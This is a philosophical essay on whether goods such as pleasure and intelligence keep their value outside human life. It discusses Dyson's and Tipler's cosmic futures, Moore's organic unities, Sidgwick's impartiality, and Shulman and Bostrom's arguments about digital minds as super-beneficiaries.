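# Whether intelligence, pleasure and power keep their value outside human life

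## The question and the terms it needs

The theory of value is the branch of ethics concerned with which things are good and what makes them good. Many philosophers count intelligence, pleasure and power as goods, and the examples nearly always come from human lives, such as a student who finally follows a proof or a town council with the power to get a bridge built. Philosophers disagree about whether these things would keep their value in beings that live nothing like a human life, or in a universe that held one of them in enormous quantity and little else. Some think the value would remain and would grow with the amount. Others think it would shrink or disappear, because the human setting is part of what makes these things good.

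### A dispute about storing everything

The disagreement took a concrete form when physicists began to calculate how long life could last. In *Time without end* (1979), Freeman Dyson asked whether life could go on for ever in a universe that expands and cools without limit. He first considered whether consciousness depends on the particular molecules in a person's head or only on their structure, so that a copy of the brain in other materials would think it was the same person. Dyson did not claim to know, but he took "structure" as a working hypothesis because otherwise life needs warmth and liquid water and must end when the supply of free energy does. If structure is enough, life could move into something like a cloud of dust grains that carry electric charges and signal to one another.

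Dyson assumed that a copy of such a creature, built to run at a lower temperature, would have the same experiences at a speed proportional to the temperature. Its power use would fall with the square of the temperature, so each experience would take less energy. But the heat it can radiate away falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it can no longer get rid of its waste heat. Dyson therefore had it hibernate. In his worked example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. The time the creature experiences then grows without limit as *t*^(1/4), while its power use falls as *t*^(−9/8), so the total energy it uses is finite. A society as complex as present humanity could continue indefinitely on roughly the energy that the sun radiates in eight hours.

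The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler went further in a book of 1986. Their Final Anthropic Principle, which Counterbalance's *The Strong Anthropic Principle*, an online entry on science and religion, quotes in full, holds that intelligent information-processing must come into existence and will then never die out. They expected self-replicating machines to carry human culture across the cosmos until it reached what they called the Omega Point. In that final state life has gained control of all matter and forces in every logically possible universe, and has stored an infinite amount of information. (Their scheme needs a universe that eventually collapses and Dyson's needs one that does not, so at most one of the two can come true. The question about value is the same for both.)

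The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992), replied that nobody had explained why storing all this information would be such a good thing. Following Aristotle, she pointed out that people store things to use them, so storage cannot be the aim of anything, "let alone everything". Earlier in the article she made a similar complaint about misers, who save but have nothing to save for. She suspected that the physicists' real aim was to avoid death. Dyson's future also seemed thin to her because, with energy scarce and nothing else happening around them, the programs in the dust could presumably do some mathematics and talk quietly about it between long sleeps.

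Her book of the same year, *Science as Salvation*, also criticises other hopes of this kind, among them immortality, humans without bodies and mastery of the universe. She objected partly to their picture of human beings. In a passage that James Gustafson quotes in *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation* (1993), a review of the book, she complains that these visions treat the body as a rather unsatisfactory ship for the intellect, and that they combine a "mindless exaltation of that intellect" with contempt for natural feeling. She also often traces such visions to a reckless appetite for power, as *Pork Pie in the Sky*, a journal editorial about the book, remarks. The editorial repeats her quotation from J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 expected humanity to reorganise the stars into efficient heat-engines. Dyson, Barrow and Tipler all acknowledged Bernal's influence.

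Midgley overstated the physicists' silence about their reasons. In the paper she quotes, Dyson explains why he wants a memory of endlessly growing capacity. He thought it would hardly be worthwhile to be immortal if one had to erase every trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. Tipler thought that a being that truly exists for ever ought to be able to think something new. *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), which restates a definition from the 1986 book, points out that a computer with a fixed, finite memory that ran for ever would eventually repeat itself and have every one of its thoughts an infinite number of times. Tipler took it as generally agreed that such a universe would be morally repugnant or meaningless.

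Midgley's quotations also make the physicists' hopes seem emptier than they were. Her version of Dyson's list of what an endless future would contain leaves out "new worlds to explore". She quotes Barrow and Tipler on storing all possible "bits of information", but Counterbalance's text of the same passage has "bits of knowledge". The difference matters somewhat, because knowledge requires someone who knows it, while a disc in a drawer can hold information that nobody will ever understand.

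Still, in giving their reasons, Dyson and Tipler concede what Midgley took from Aristotle. Both want the storage for a purpose, either to keep hold of one's past or to have new thoughts. The harder questions are why it would be good for new thoughts to go on without end, for whom it would be good, and whether it would be as good in a cloud of dust as in a human life.

### Kinds of value

A bus ticket has **instrumental value** because it is worth having as a means to something else, and it loses that value once the journey is over. An evening with an old friend may also have useful results, but most people would want it even without them. What people value for its own sake has **final value**.

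The philosopher Rem B. Edwards, in *The Final Anthropic Principle*, uses this distinction to criticize Barrow and Tipler. He reads them as treating present human lives as mere means to the Omega Point. Edwards argues that if life now were good only as a means, a longer and grander life later could also only be a means, to something grander still that never arrives. Whatever would make the Omega Point worth reaching (he mentions knowledge and power) must already be worth having in the smaller amounts that people have today. This seems right as an objection to anyone who places all value at the end of time.

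It is less clear that Barrow and Tipler do so. The passage Edwards quotes from them gives present-day life "cosmic significance" because of what later life may accomplish, and a life can have that sort of significance and also be well worth living apart from it. Edwards also grants that more of a good thing is generally better than less. This concedes a lot to anyone who hopes to fill the cosmos with good things, but he adds that length alone has no value, since an everlasting hell would last as long as an everlasting heaven.

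Edwards, like many philosophers, uses "intrinsic" for what is good for its own sake. In a stricter sense, a thing has **intrinsic value** if its value depends only on its own internal nature, so that it is worth the same in every setting. The pleasant warmth of a bath plausibly has such value, since that feeling may be equally good whoever has it and whatever else is going on. By contrast, a man may treasure his grandmother's wedding ring for its own sake but refuse to swap it for a perfect duplicate, which has the same internal nature but lacks the history. If he is right to refuse, the ring has final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake, without having intrinsic value in the strict sense. Philosophers who accept such cases speak of conditional value, or of organic wholes when the thing and its surroundings together are better than the sum of the parts.

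Much of the disagreement over the cosmic future depends on whether intelligence, pleasure and power keep their value outside human life. Someone can agree that understanding is worth having for its own sake and still deny that it would be worth the same anywhere.

Some things are **good for** someone, as eight hours of sound sleep is for the sleeper. Other things seem good without benefiting anyone. A woman may think it good that an ancient painting lies intact in a sealed cave that nobody will ever open, though this benefits neither her nor anyone else. If she is right, the painting's survival is **good absolutely**. Some philosophers doubt that anything is good absolutely.

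Both ideas appear in the physicists' writings, and they can lead to different conclusions. When Dyson says what he would like "our descendants" to have, he is thinking of what would be good for them. Tipler, in a later essay that Edwards quotes, argues that value is connected with life, so life must persist indefinitely if value is to remain in the universe. He seems concerned with how much good the universe contains, whoever enjoys it. A person who cares only about what is good for someone can ask whom the Omega Point would benefit, and may reasonably feel unmoved if the answer is beings who will exist only if someone sets out to create them.

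### Three meanings of "human context"

Philosophers can mean quite different things when they say that a good needs its human context. Memory, the good Dyson was anxious to preserve, illustrates the difference.

They may mean the life of the species. Human beings have to recognise faces, keep promises and find their way home, and a good memory is good because of its place in that kind of life. Midgley's objection to exalting the intellect fits this meaning. Gustafson reports that Midgley asked, in an earlier book, why human excellence should not involve "our whole nature" rather than only a single faculty such as reason.

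They may mean a social practice, a cooperative activity like chess or medicine that has its own standards of doing well. Remembering a thousand openings is valuable by the standards of chess. In a world where nobody had ever played chess, remembering the same sequences of moves would not have that value.

Or they may mean one person's life as a whole. A woman's memory of her first day at work may matter to her because of everything that followed, and the same images would lack that importance in a stranger's mind. Dyson's worry about erasing all trace of one's origins is of this sort, though he raises it about an entire civilisation.

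A being can lose its place in one of these settings and keep it in the others. Dyson's dust clouds would no longer share in the life of the human species. But they might still do mathematics together, as Midgley half-jokingly supposed, and so continue a practice that human beings began. Each might also have a long and connected history of its own. Anyone who argues that their goods would be worthless because they lack a human context has to specify which context is missing.

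### Three claims about goods outside human lives

People who doubt that a good would survive outside human life also run together three claims:

- (a) The good happens to arise only in human lives.
- (b) Outside such lives the thing itself cannot exist.
- (c) The thing can exist there, but it is worthless.

Where a good has come from so far does not settle where it could be produced. The coffee plant is native to Africa, but people also grow it in Brazil. Similarly, someone who wants the universe to contain as much enjoyment of music as possible might propose to build billions of Dyson's dust clouds and play them string quartets. A critic who objects that only human beings have ever enjoyed string quartets is asserting (a), and the builder can agree without giving up the plan.

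Claim (b) raises a real difficulty. If it is true, the clouds would register every note and enjoy none of it, perhaps because enjoyment requires a living body, and the builder would produce a great deal of signalling dust but no additional enjoyment. If (c) is true, the clouds would enjoy the music, but their enjoyment would add nothing to the value of the universe, since it would belong to no life in which enjoying music has a point. If the value of the project is the amount of enjoyment multiplied by the worth of each unit, (b) makes the amount zero and (c) makes the worth zero. Claim (a) means only that the amount has been zero so far, and the builder intends to change that.

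The two serious claims need different evidence, and an answer to one may not answer the other. Dyson's question about matter and structure bears on (b), as does Midgley's charge that it is a groundless superstition to think that people are really the same as computer programs. Tipler foresaw the complaint that an eternity of information-processing would be horrid. He replied that listening, enjoying, worshipping and loving all *are* information-processing at the level of physics, in the way that all human activities depend on food without being reducible to eating. If he is right, this answers (b), at least for these activities. It does not answer (c), because a critic can accept that there would be love in the machine and still ask what it would be worth there.

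Midgley's remark that storage is for use is nearer to (c), but it shows only that stored information is not worth having for its own sake. It leaves open whether the user has to be human.

There are two main positions on (b) and (c). According to the first, intelligence, pleasure and power are good as parts of a human life, a social practice or the flourishing of some living creature, and a universe filled with only one of them would be worth little or nothing. On this view, anyone who wants more good in the world should look after the lives and practices that these things are part of.

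The other position, abstract maximisation, is that people can identify by careful thought what is good about intelligence, pleasure and power apart from any setting, and that the same good is worth as much wherever it occurs. On this view, more of it is always better, so the best future is the one that contains the most of it, whether or not anything human remains.

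## Judging a good by itself

Anyone who hopes to fill the universe with one good thing needs to know what that thing is worth by itself. The most direct way to find out is to imagine it existing alone and ask how good it would be. Plato applied a version of this test to pleasure and to thought, and G. E. Moore made it the central method of his theory of value.

### Two lives that nobody would choose

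In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates questions Protarchus, who is defending pleasure. They first agree that the good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing more, and that every intelligent being must want it. Socrates then suggests that they examine a life of pleasure without thought and a life of thought without pleasure. If either life lacks something, the pleasure or thought it contains cannot be the good.

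In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus says he would happily spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without knowledge, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he would not remember past pleasures, and without the power to calculate, he could not look forward to future ones, so Socrates says he would be living the life of an oyster. Protarchus has no answer. He also rejects a life of knowing and remembering everything but feeling neither pleasure nor pain. He thinks everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and intelligence.

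If a life of pure pleasure lacks something, then pleasure is not the only good, but each of the oyster's pleasures might still be worth a little, just as bread is food even though nobody would choose to live on it alone. Protarchus also judges the oyster's life as someone who has a memory to lose, while the oyster would miss nothing. Socrates would reject this last point because he holds that the true good would attract every creature able to live by it, and that anyone who chose differently would do so from ignorance or necessity.

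Philebus then objects that thought has failed the test as badly as pleasure. Socrates concedes this about his own mind but exempts "the true mind, which is also divine". Plato thus allows for a being that needs only thought, although Socrates does not argue here that such a being would lack nothing.

### Moore's empty worlds

In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore compared worlds, as Plato had compared lives, to find out what is good absolutely. Henry Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore answered that he did think it rational. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which no one has ever lived or ever could. One contains everything they most admire in this world, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is one heap of filth. Moore still thought it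 better that the beautiful world should exist. If he is right, beauty adds to the value of the universe even when no one can observe it.

Moore admitted that the case was extreme and that in real life there would always be something better to do than beautify a place nobody will see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he weakened his claim later in the same book, writing that beauty alone has little value and perhaps none. By 1912 he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness.

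Moore also used the method against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. *Hedonism* quotes the oyster passage, and Moore then asks whether people would value a pleasure that nobody was ever conscious of. He thought they plainly would not, or not much. Such a pleasure is impossible on many theories of what pleasure is, but Moore considered this irrelevant. Even if pleasure and consciousness always came together, a person could still ask which of them made the combination worth having. A hedonist who answers "pleasure" has to treat consciousness as a mere means.

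Moore conceded that most hedonists had really meant the consciousness of pleasure, so he tested that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports that in 1912 he compared a world containing only pleasure with a world that also has knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities, but slightly less pleasure. He thought it absurd to prefer the first. Many people will agree, but the two worlds contain nearly the same amount of pleasure, and someone who shares Moore's reaction may still be unsure what to say if the first world held a trillion times as much.

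### What a part is worth inside a whole

Imagining things one at a time can mislead people about the value of combinations, as Moore recognised. An unseen painting has little value by itself. Consciousness by itself doesn't seem to have much either, since being aware of a blank wall may be worth nothing. Yet being aware of a beautiful painting is very good. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore concluded that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic.

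A part of such a whole resembles a means, because the good thing cannot exist without it. But a means is necessary only because of the laws of nature. Under different laws, people could have the same good without it, whereas no change in those laws could give someone the experience of seeing a painting without seeing it. Moore insisted, however, that a part does not become good by belonging to something good, just as neither stone in a pair of stones is itself two. The part "retains exactly the same value" inside the whole and outside it. Moore thought that if a living arm is worth nothing apart from a body, it is also worth nothing on the body, and that people who praise its value "as a part" are praising the value of the body.

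On this account the arithmetic is simple. If one thing is worth *a* alone and another is worth *b*, the two combined are worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is an extra value that belongs to the combination. The extra can be negative. Michael Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, works through a case in which John takes pleasure in Mary's pain. He gives John's being pleased a value of +5 and the whole state a value of −10, so the combination must contribute −15. (Zimmerman says that he plucked the numbers out of thin air.)

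By the same arithmetic, something worthless alone can add a great deal of value to a whole. Sidgwick had argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, and so pleasure must be the only thing good in itself. Moore replied that this does not follow. Even if nothing is good without pleasure, love or the awareness of beauty may add greatly to the value once pleasure is present.

Other philosophers think the value of the part itself can change. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers had confused the distinction between final and instrumental value with the one between intrinsic and conditional value. Her best-known example of something with both final and conditional value is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake because of its role in their lives. Immanuel Kant held such a view about happiness, which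 he thought good only in someone with a good will.

In *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), Shelly Kagan argues more cautiously that philosophers should leave open the possibility that a thing's value for its own sake depends partly on its relations to other things, and sometimes even on its usefulness. He considers the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which, like the grandmother's wedding ring, would owe its special value to its history. Jonathan Dancy goes furthest, arguing in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) that even the value a thing has in itself can vary with its context, and allowing that something good in one setting may be bad in another.

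Thomas Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) points out that the two approaches can always agree about the value of a whole. Where Moore adds an extra *c* for the combination, his opponents can add the same amount to one of the parts. They still disagree about where the value is located, and there are examples that favour each side. If John's pleasure is still good when he gloats over Mary, then something in the scene is worth celebrating, which Zimmerman finds very odd. It seems more natural to say that this pleasure was never good. The example of punishment, however, favours Moore. Suppose it is good that a cruel man suffers for what he did. If his suffering has itself become good, the right response to it would be only joy, but most decent people who approve of the punishment also feel some sorrow at the pain. Moore can explain the sorrow, because on his view the pain is still just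 as bad.

The more theoretical arguments are also inconclusive. Dancy (2021), in *Moore's Account of Vindictive Punishment*, objects that on Moore's account the parts of a whole "can contribute value that they have not got". A defender of Moore could reply that the extra value belongs to the combination and not to the parts, as a harmony belongs to two notes together. *Two kinds of holism about values*, which compares Moore and Dancy, sides with Moore, partly because his account needs fewer values and partly because it keeps a connection between values and reasons that Dancy himself accepts. Dancy, however, uses such a connection to support the opposite conclusion.

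### When more can make up for less

Suppose a whole human life is worth 100 and the pleasure in it, taken alone, is worth 1. On Moore's view, the other 99 come from the other parts of the life and from how all the parts fit together. Keeping only the pleasure loses 99 per cent of the value, but the pleasure is still worth 1, because a part keeps its value everywhere. If the values of separate pleasures add up, 101 such pleasures are worth more than the life.

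Suppose instead that pleasure has conditional value and is good only within a life. Then an isolated pleasure is worth 0, and so is any number of them together.

Both sides in this example agree that the life is worth 100 and that its context matters enormously. They disagree about whether anything of value remains without that context. The table adds two more possibilities, and in all four cases the life as a whole is worth 100.

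| What someone believes about the pleasure | Its value within the life | Its value alone | 1,000 of them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a small value that it keeps everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| It has no value of its own anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is good, but only within a life | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| It is much better within a life, but still slightly good outside | 30 | 0.5 | 500 |

Moore thought that pleasure alone has limited value and may have none. He could accept either of the beliefs on which its value stays constant, but not that pleasure is worth 30 in a life and nothing outside it. Someone who agrees with him about parts, and who also thinks that pleasure itself makes lives better, must therefore grant that isolated pleasure is worth something. Dancy can avoid this conclusion, but his view doesn't require him to, since a value that varies with context may shrink without disappearing.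 To rule out the universe of isolated pleasures, a critic has to show that pleasure's value outside a life is zero or negative, which doesn't follow from the premise that context matters.

The usual examples of conditional value do not show that pleasure must be part of a life to be good. A pen needs a history to be special, and a frying pan needs a kitchen to be useful, but pleasure may not depend on its surroundings in either way. Malicious pleasure may even suggest the opposite, because its connection to someone's suffering spoils it, and an isolated pleasure has no such connection. If Kant is right that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, then a universe of pleasures without wills is worthless. But that conclusion depends on Kant's particular condition and does not follow merely from the view that there are conditions of some kind.

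Another way to resist the arithmetic is to deny that enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. W. D. Ross found it incredible that pleasure, if enough people enjoyed it for long enough, could counterbalance the virtue of a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean that any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. On a view like this, each isolated pleasure can have some value, but no number of them equals one good life.

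### Trouble with imagining things alone

Taken literally, Moore's test is impossible. A universe couldn't contain only John's being pleased at noon, because that state requires both John and a time. Zimmerman therefore adopts a repair by Noah Lemos, in which the judge only has to *think* about one state by itself, keeping everything related to it out of mind so that it doesn't affect the judgment. This removes the need to imagine such a universe, but it relies on people's ability to ignore things on purpose.

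Some goods are harder to judge by themselves. To know that Paris is in France, a person must have a true belief, and its truth depends on Paris as well as the person's mind. Anyone who takes away everything except that mind is judging a belief rather than knowledge. Similarly, a judge who imagines Lincoln's pen in an empty universe, with no Lincoln and no proclamation, has removed what supposedly gave the pen its value. The test therefore looks rigged to someone who believes in conditional value.

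Followers of Ross reply that value belongs to facts, so the good thing is the fact that the frying pan has a certain place in someone's life, not the pan itself. A judge can consider that whole fact by itself, relations included, so the test is fair to every good. This reply is reasonable, but it is little help to someone who wants to extract a good and mass-produce it. If the valuable thing is a woman's enjoying her daughter's wedding, including the daughter and the years spent raising her, then copying only the feeling does not copy the valuable thing.

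Zimmerman describes a range of theories about how much a state must include to have value. At one end every state has some value, however little it includes, and at the other only the entire world does. He suspects that the truth lies in between. He thinks that "John is pleased", with no mention of what pleases him, includes too little to be good, bad or even neutral. This idea is compatible with hedonism and leaves room for isolated pleasures to have value. A simple hedonist can say that a pleasure needs only a definite intensity and duration to have a value, whatever it is about, so that a pleasure of intensity 5 lasting 10 units of time is worth 50. The isolated pleasures in a maximiser's universe would have a definite intensity and duration, so this hedonist could assign them a value too.

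Even where the test makes sense, people's reactions to it may be unreliable. *Organic Unities* (Chris Heathwood, 2013) gives the example that many people think a varied life is better than a monotonous one even if the days in each are equally good. Critics reply that variety is normally useful because it prevents boredom, and that people may mistake this usefulness for value in itself. Protarchus might be making a similar mistake about the oyster, because in ordinary life a creature without memory or foresight soon runs out of pleasures. Socrates partly guards against this by promising Protarchus the greatest pleasures for an entire lifetime, so that he would not need his wits to obtain them, and the life still seems unappealing.

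The disagreement between Moore and Sidgwick is more worrying. Two careful philosophers gave opposite answers about whether unseen beauty has value, and one of them later changed his mind. Moore never claimed that such judgements were infallible, and he thought many disputes in ethics arise because people are unclear about what they are judging. That may explain some disagreements, but it is hard to see how it explains this one, because the case is so clear.

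The method also has trouble distinguishing a very small value from none. When Moore says that beauty alone has little value or none, the difference hardly matters for any choice a person in 1903 could face. It matters a great deal to someone planning to produce 10^30 of something, because even a tiny value multiplied by that number may be enormous. Few people who imagine a single isolated pleasure could honestly say that its value is zero rather than one millionth. The maximiser has the same problem, since the figure of 1 in the illustration would have to come from the same kind of judgement.

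## The case for maximising goods wherever they occur

If an isolated pleasure has even a small value that it keeps everywhere, then enough isolated pleasures are worth more than a good human life. Many philosophers would treat this as a reason to doubt the premise, but a maximiser accepts the conclusion. The reasoning has five steps, and most people accept the early ones in ordinary life:

1. Some states, such as enjoying oneself, are good in themselves.
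2. How good such a state is does not depend on who is in it.
3. Equal amounts of good therefore count equally.
4. The amounts add up.
5. So more is always better, in whatever form yields the most.

Suppose there are *n* beings, and *w*₁ is the amount of good in the first one's life, *w*₂ the amount in the second one's, and so on. Total value is then

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

If each being of some kind uses resources *r* and has a life worth *w*, then a stock of resources *R* supports *R*/*r* of them, and their lives are worth *R* × (*w*/*r*) in total. Nothing else about the beings affects this total. Since the stock is fixed, a maximiser gets the largest total by choosing the kind of being with the highest *w*/*r*, or value per unit of resources. A human life worth 100 that uses 50 units scores 2. A tiny mind whose whole life is worth 1 but uses only 0.1 units scores 10, so the same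 stock would produce five times as much value if it supported tiny minds. A maximiser can therefore think very highly of human lives and still prefer to use the resources for tiny minds.

### The point of view of the universe

The classic defence of the middle steps comes from Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*. He began with prudence. A sensible person does not prefer a smaller good today to a larger one next year merely because it comes sooner, so one person's good is a quantity whose parts lie at different times. Sidgwick thought that universal good is a quantity in the same way, with parts in different lives. He found it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case. He also found it evident that a rational being should aim at good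 generally and not just at some part of it. (He held, however, that it is no less reasonable for people to take their own happiness as their ultimate end, and he never fully reconciled the two.)

Following these principles, Sidgwick counted the pleasures of animals and thought that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. He also noticed that utilitarians had overlooked a question about population. If 1,000 people with an average happiness of 10 could become 3,000 people with an average of 4, the total would rise from 10,000 to 12,000, so the larger population is better on his principle of maximising total happiness. He conceded that such exactness looks absurd when any real estimate would be rough, but he saw no reason to calculate less accurately than the case allows.

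Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's principle in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), partly by asking where moral beliefs come from. Natural selection would favour people who care most about their own children and about neighbours who return favours, so it can explain those attitudes whether or not they are justified. It is much harder to see how caring equally about distant strangers would have helped anyone reproduce. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that the belief in impartiality is more likely to come from reason. The argument gives some support to impartiality, but not to the claim that pleasure is good, which evolution could easily have led people to believe.

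Defenders of maximising point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts that a benefit to one person can justify a loss to another. This is a fair reply to people who think gains and losses in different lives can never be weighed together. It does not show that only the sum matters, since many supporters of such taxes care about who is worst off.

Defenders of impartiality can appeal to history. People once gave little or no weight to the interests of slaves, foreigners and animals, and moral progress has largely meant no longer discounting a good because of whose it is. Maximisers hope to continue this progress. But the reformers were concerned with beings who already existed and were being mistreated. Abolitionists wanted enslaved people to be free, and did not infer that the world needed more free people. The history therefore supports counting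 equal goods equally much better than it supports creating more beings to have them.

Impartiality also doesn't settle the main dispute. Someone who thinks that pleasure is good only within a life can agree that equal goods count equally, whoever has them, but deny that an isolated pleasure is an equal good. The claim that a state's value doesn't depend on who is in it is plausible for two people in similar circumstances, but the maximiser also needs that value to stay the same across every difference in setting.

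Sidgwick had an argument that would close this gap. He considered a man who would rather know a painful truth than rely on comforting fictions. This man prefers a relation between his mind and the facts, since he would think he had chosen badly if the "truth" turned out to be false. Sidgwick thought that on calm reflection people can justify caring about such relations only on the grounds that they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. If so, only the conscious state matters in itself, and an exact copy of it would be worth as much anywhere. He added that people tend to honour branches of knowledge roughly in proportion to their usefulness, but admitted that several cultivated people value knowledge and art independently of pleasure. His case depends mostly on an intuition that his former student Moore did not share.

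### Minds that get more from the same resources

The question of which beings yield the most good became more practical when philosophers began to consider conscious computers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Assuming that suitable machines could be conscious, they describe nine ways in which digital minds might be super-beneficiaries.

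| Path | What a digital mind might gain | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Fast, exact copying, limited mainly by hardware | Almost any view of welfare |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or medicine | Almost any view |
| Subjective speed | Many years of experience in one calendar year | Almost any view |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasure, without boredom or tolerance | Views that value pleasure |
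| Hedonic range | Pleasures beyond the reach of human brains | Views that value pleasure |
| Cheap preferences | Desires that are very easy to satisfy | Views that value getting what one wants |
| Strong preferences | Desires of superhuman strength | Views that value getting what one wants |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, virtue, achievement and friendship | Views with a list of goods, or an ideal of flourishing |
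| Mind scale | A more efficient size than the human one | Almost any view |

The gains could be large. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains a human being for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. Running minds faster adds less. Up to a point, doubling a mind's speed takes about twice as much hardware, so a given amount of hardware still produces about the same amount of experience. Speed matters more to people who care about particular individuals, because it lets an existing mind have far more life.

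Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no meal or mating adds nearly as many per second. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance. Desires are even easier to satisfy. A programmer could give a machine the sole desire that at least fourteen stars should exist, which would be satisfied for billions of years without using any resources. Many people will feel that this does the machine no good, and some theories of welfare exclude unreasonable desires. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could have desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and could satisfy them with few resources in virtual reality.

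Their method assumes a lot, as their treatment of friendship shows. They suggest that friendship "perhaps" reduces to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which designers could then recombine in the most efficient form. If Moore was right about organic wholes, a list of these parts may leave out much of friendship's value, and adding up the value of each part wouldn't show how much.

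If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, the most efficient plan is to build enormous numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the most efficient plan is to build a few giant ones. It would be a strange coincidence if minds of human size were best. But Shulman and Bostrom grant that this would be less surprising if the concept of well-being is anchored in human experience or human nature, as many opponents of maximisation believe.

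Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a wide range of popular theories, digital minds could eventually produce vastly more welfare per unit of resources than biological humans. A simple utilitarian would then have to give digital minds everything and let humanity perish once it had stopped being useful. Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise instead. If digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the outcome is about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for a utilitarian. It may also be more than 90 per cent as good as possible from an ordinary human standpoint, because total wealth would be so great.

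This compromise seems wise, but the additive argument alone does not support it. If the maximum were 10^30 units of good, setting aside the human share would forgo up to 10^26 units, an enormous loss by the maximiser's own standard. The compromise depends on doubt about that standard, respect for people who reject it, and a wish to avoid conflict.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick had raised the same prospect in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should be sacrificed to them, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

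Derek Parfit replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best life anyone knows, and that nobody can really imagine this. People who recoil from the example may be imagining a greedy creature that is merely very contented. The reply weakens Nozick's objection, but it also weakens the case for building the monster, since nobody can judge that a life they cannot imagine would be worth the sacrifice.

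In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell changes the example so that the monster begins in immense suffering. Giving it great relief then seems right, even at some smaller cost to everyone else. In the paper's conclusion, which he posted as *Num Nums* (2021), he suggests that the two reactions differ because people think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

This explanation still adds up good across lives, but it changes what goes into the sum. Suppose each being counts for the square root of its welfare. A monster with a welfare of 1,000,000 then counts for 1,000, while a million modest minds with a welfare of 1 each together count for 1,000,000. The total no longer favours the monster, but it strongly favours filling the universe with modest minds.

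A crowd of this kind may be the more realistic possibility. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* complains that Shulman and Bostrom run together one being that outweighs humans by itself and many beings that do so collectively. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, report that 67 experts gave a median probability of 90 per cent that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. The median estimates also suggested that, within five years of the first such mind, digital minds could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. But most of the experts doubted that individuals with over a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. (The sample probably included too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.)

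Parfit recognised that his reply does not help when the goods are spread across a crowd, because we can easily imagine very large numbers. A critic must claim either that small goods in many lives cannot outweigh great losses in a few, much as Ross held that no amount of pleasure can outweigh virtue, or that lives containing only small goods are worth nothing.

### People as containers

Another complaint is that maximisers treat people as containers for something valuable, so that it doesn't matter if one container breaks as long as its contents can go into another. The complaint seems especially apt against plans to replace humanity with beings that hold more of it.

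Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, accepts that crude forms of utilitarianism treat people as interchangeable, and proposes a "token-pluralistic" form on which each person's welfare is a separate end. A shopkeeper who exchanges a £20 note for two tens has nothing to regret, but a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning children should save one and grieve for the other. The rescuer has weighed the two lives against each other without treating them as interchangeable. *Separate people have independent value* makes the same point in terms of desire, arguing that someone who wants each person to do well feels a different loss depending on who suffers.

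Seth Lazar, quoted in Chappell's *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), objects that the crude view is a straw man. He argues that the total just is everybody's well-being taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake also values the individuals' well-being. But a person could care about total happiness without caring about any particular individual's happiness, just as a miser who wants £1,000 does not care about any particular banknote.

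Chappell's version is more humane, but it doesn't change what the maximiser should do. If replacing humanity would produce the greatest total, a token-pluralist still has to favour it, though with regret.

### Whether there is a best state of affairs

Philippa Foot attacked an earlier premise of the argument in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues", which appeared in two versions, in 1983 and 1985. She thought that utilitarianism is compelling because of a simple idea, that it must always be wrong to choose a worse state of affairs when a better one is available. This idea is almost impossible to resist for anyone who accepts that there are better and worse states of affairs in the utilitarian's sense, so Foot rejected that assumption.

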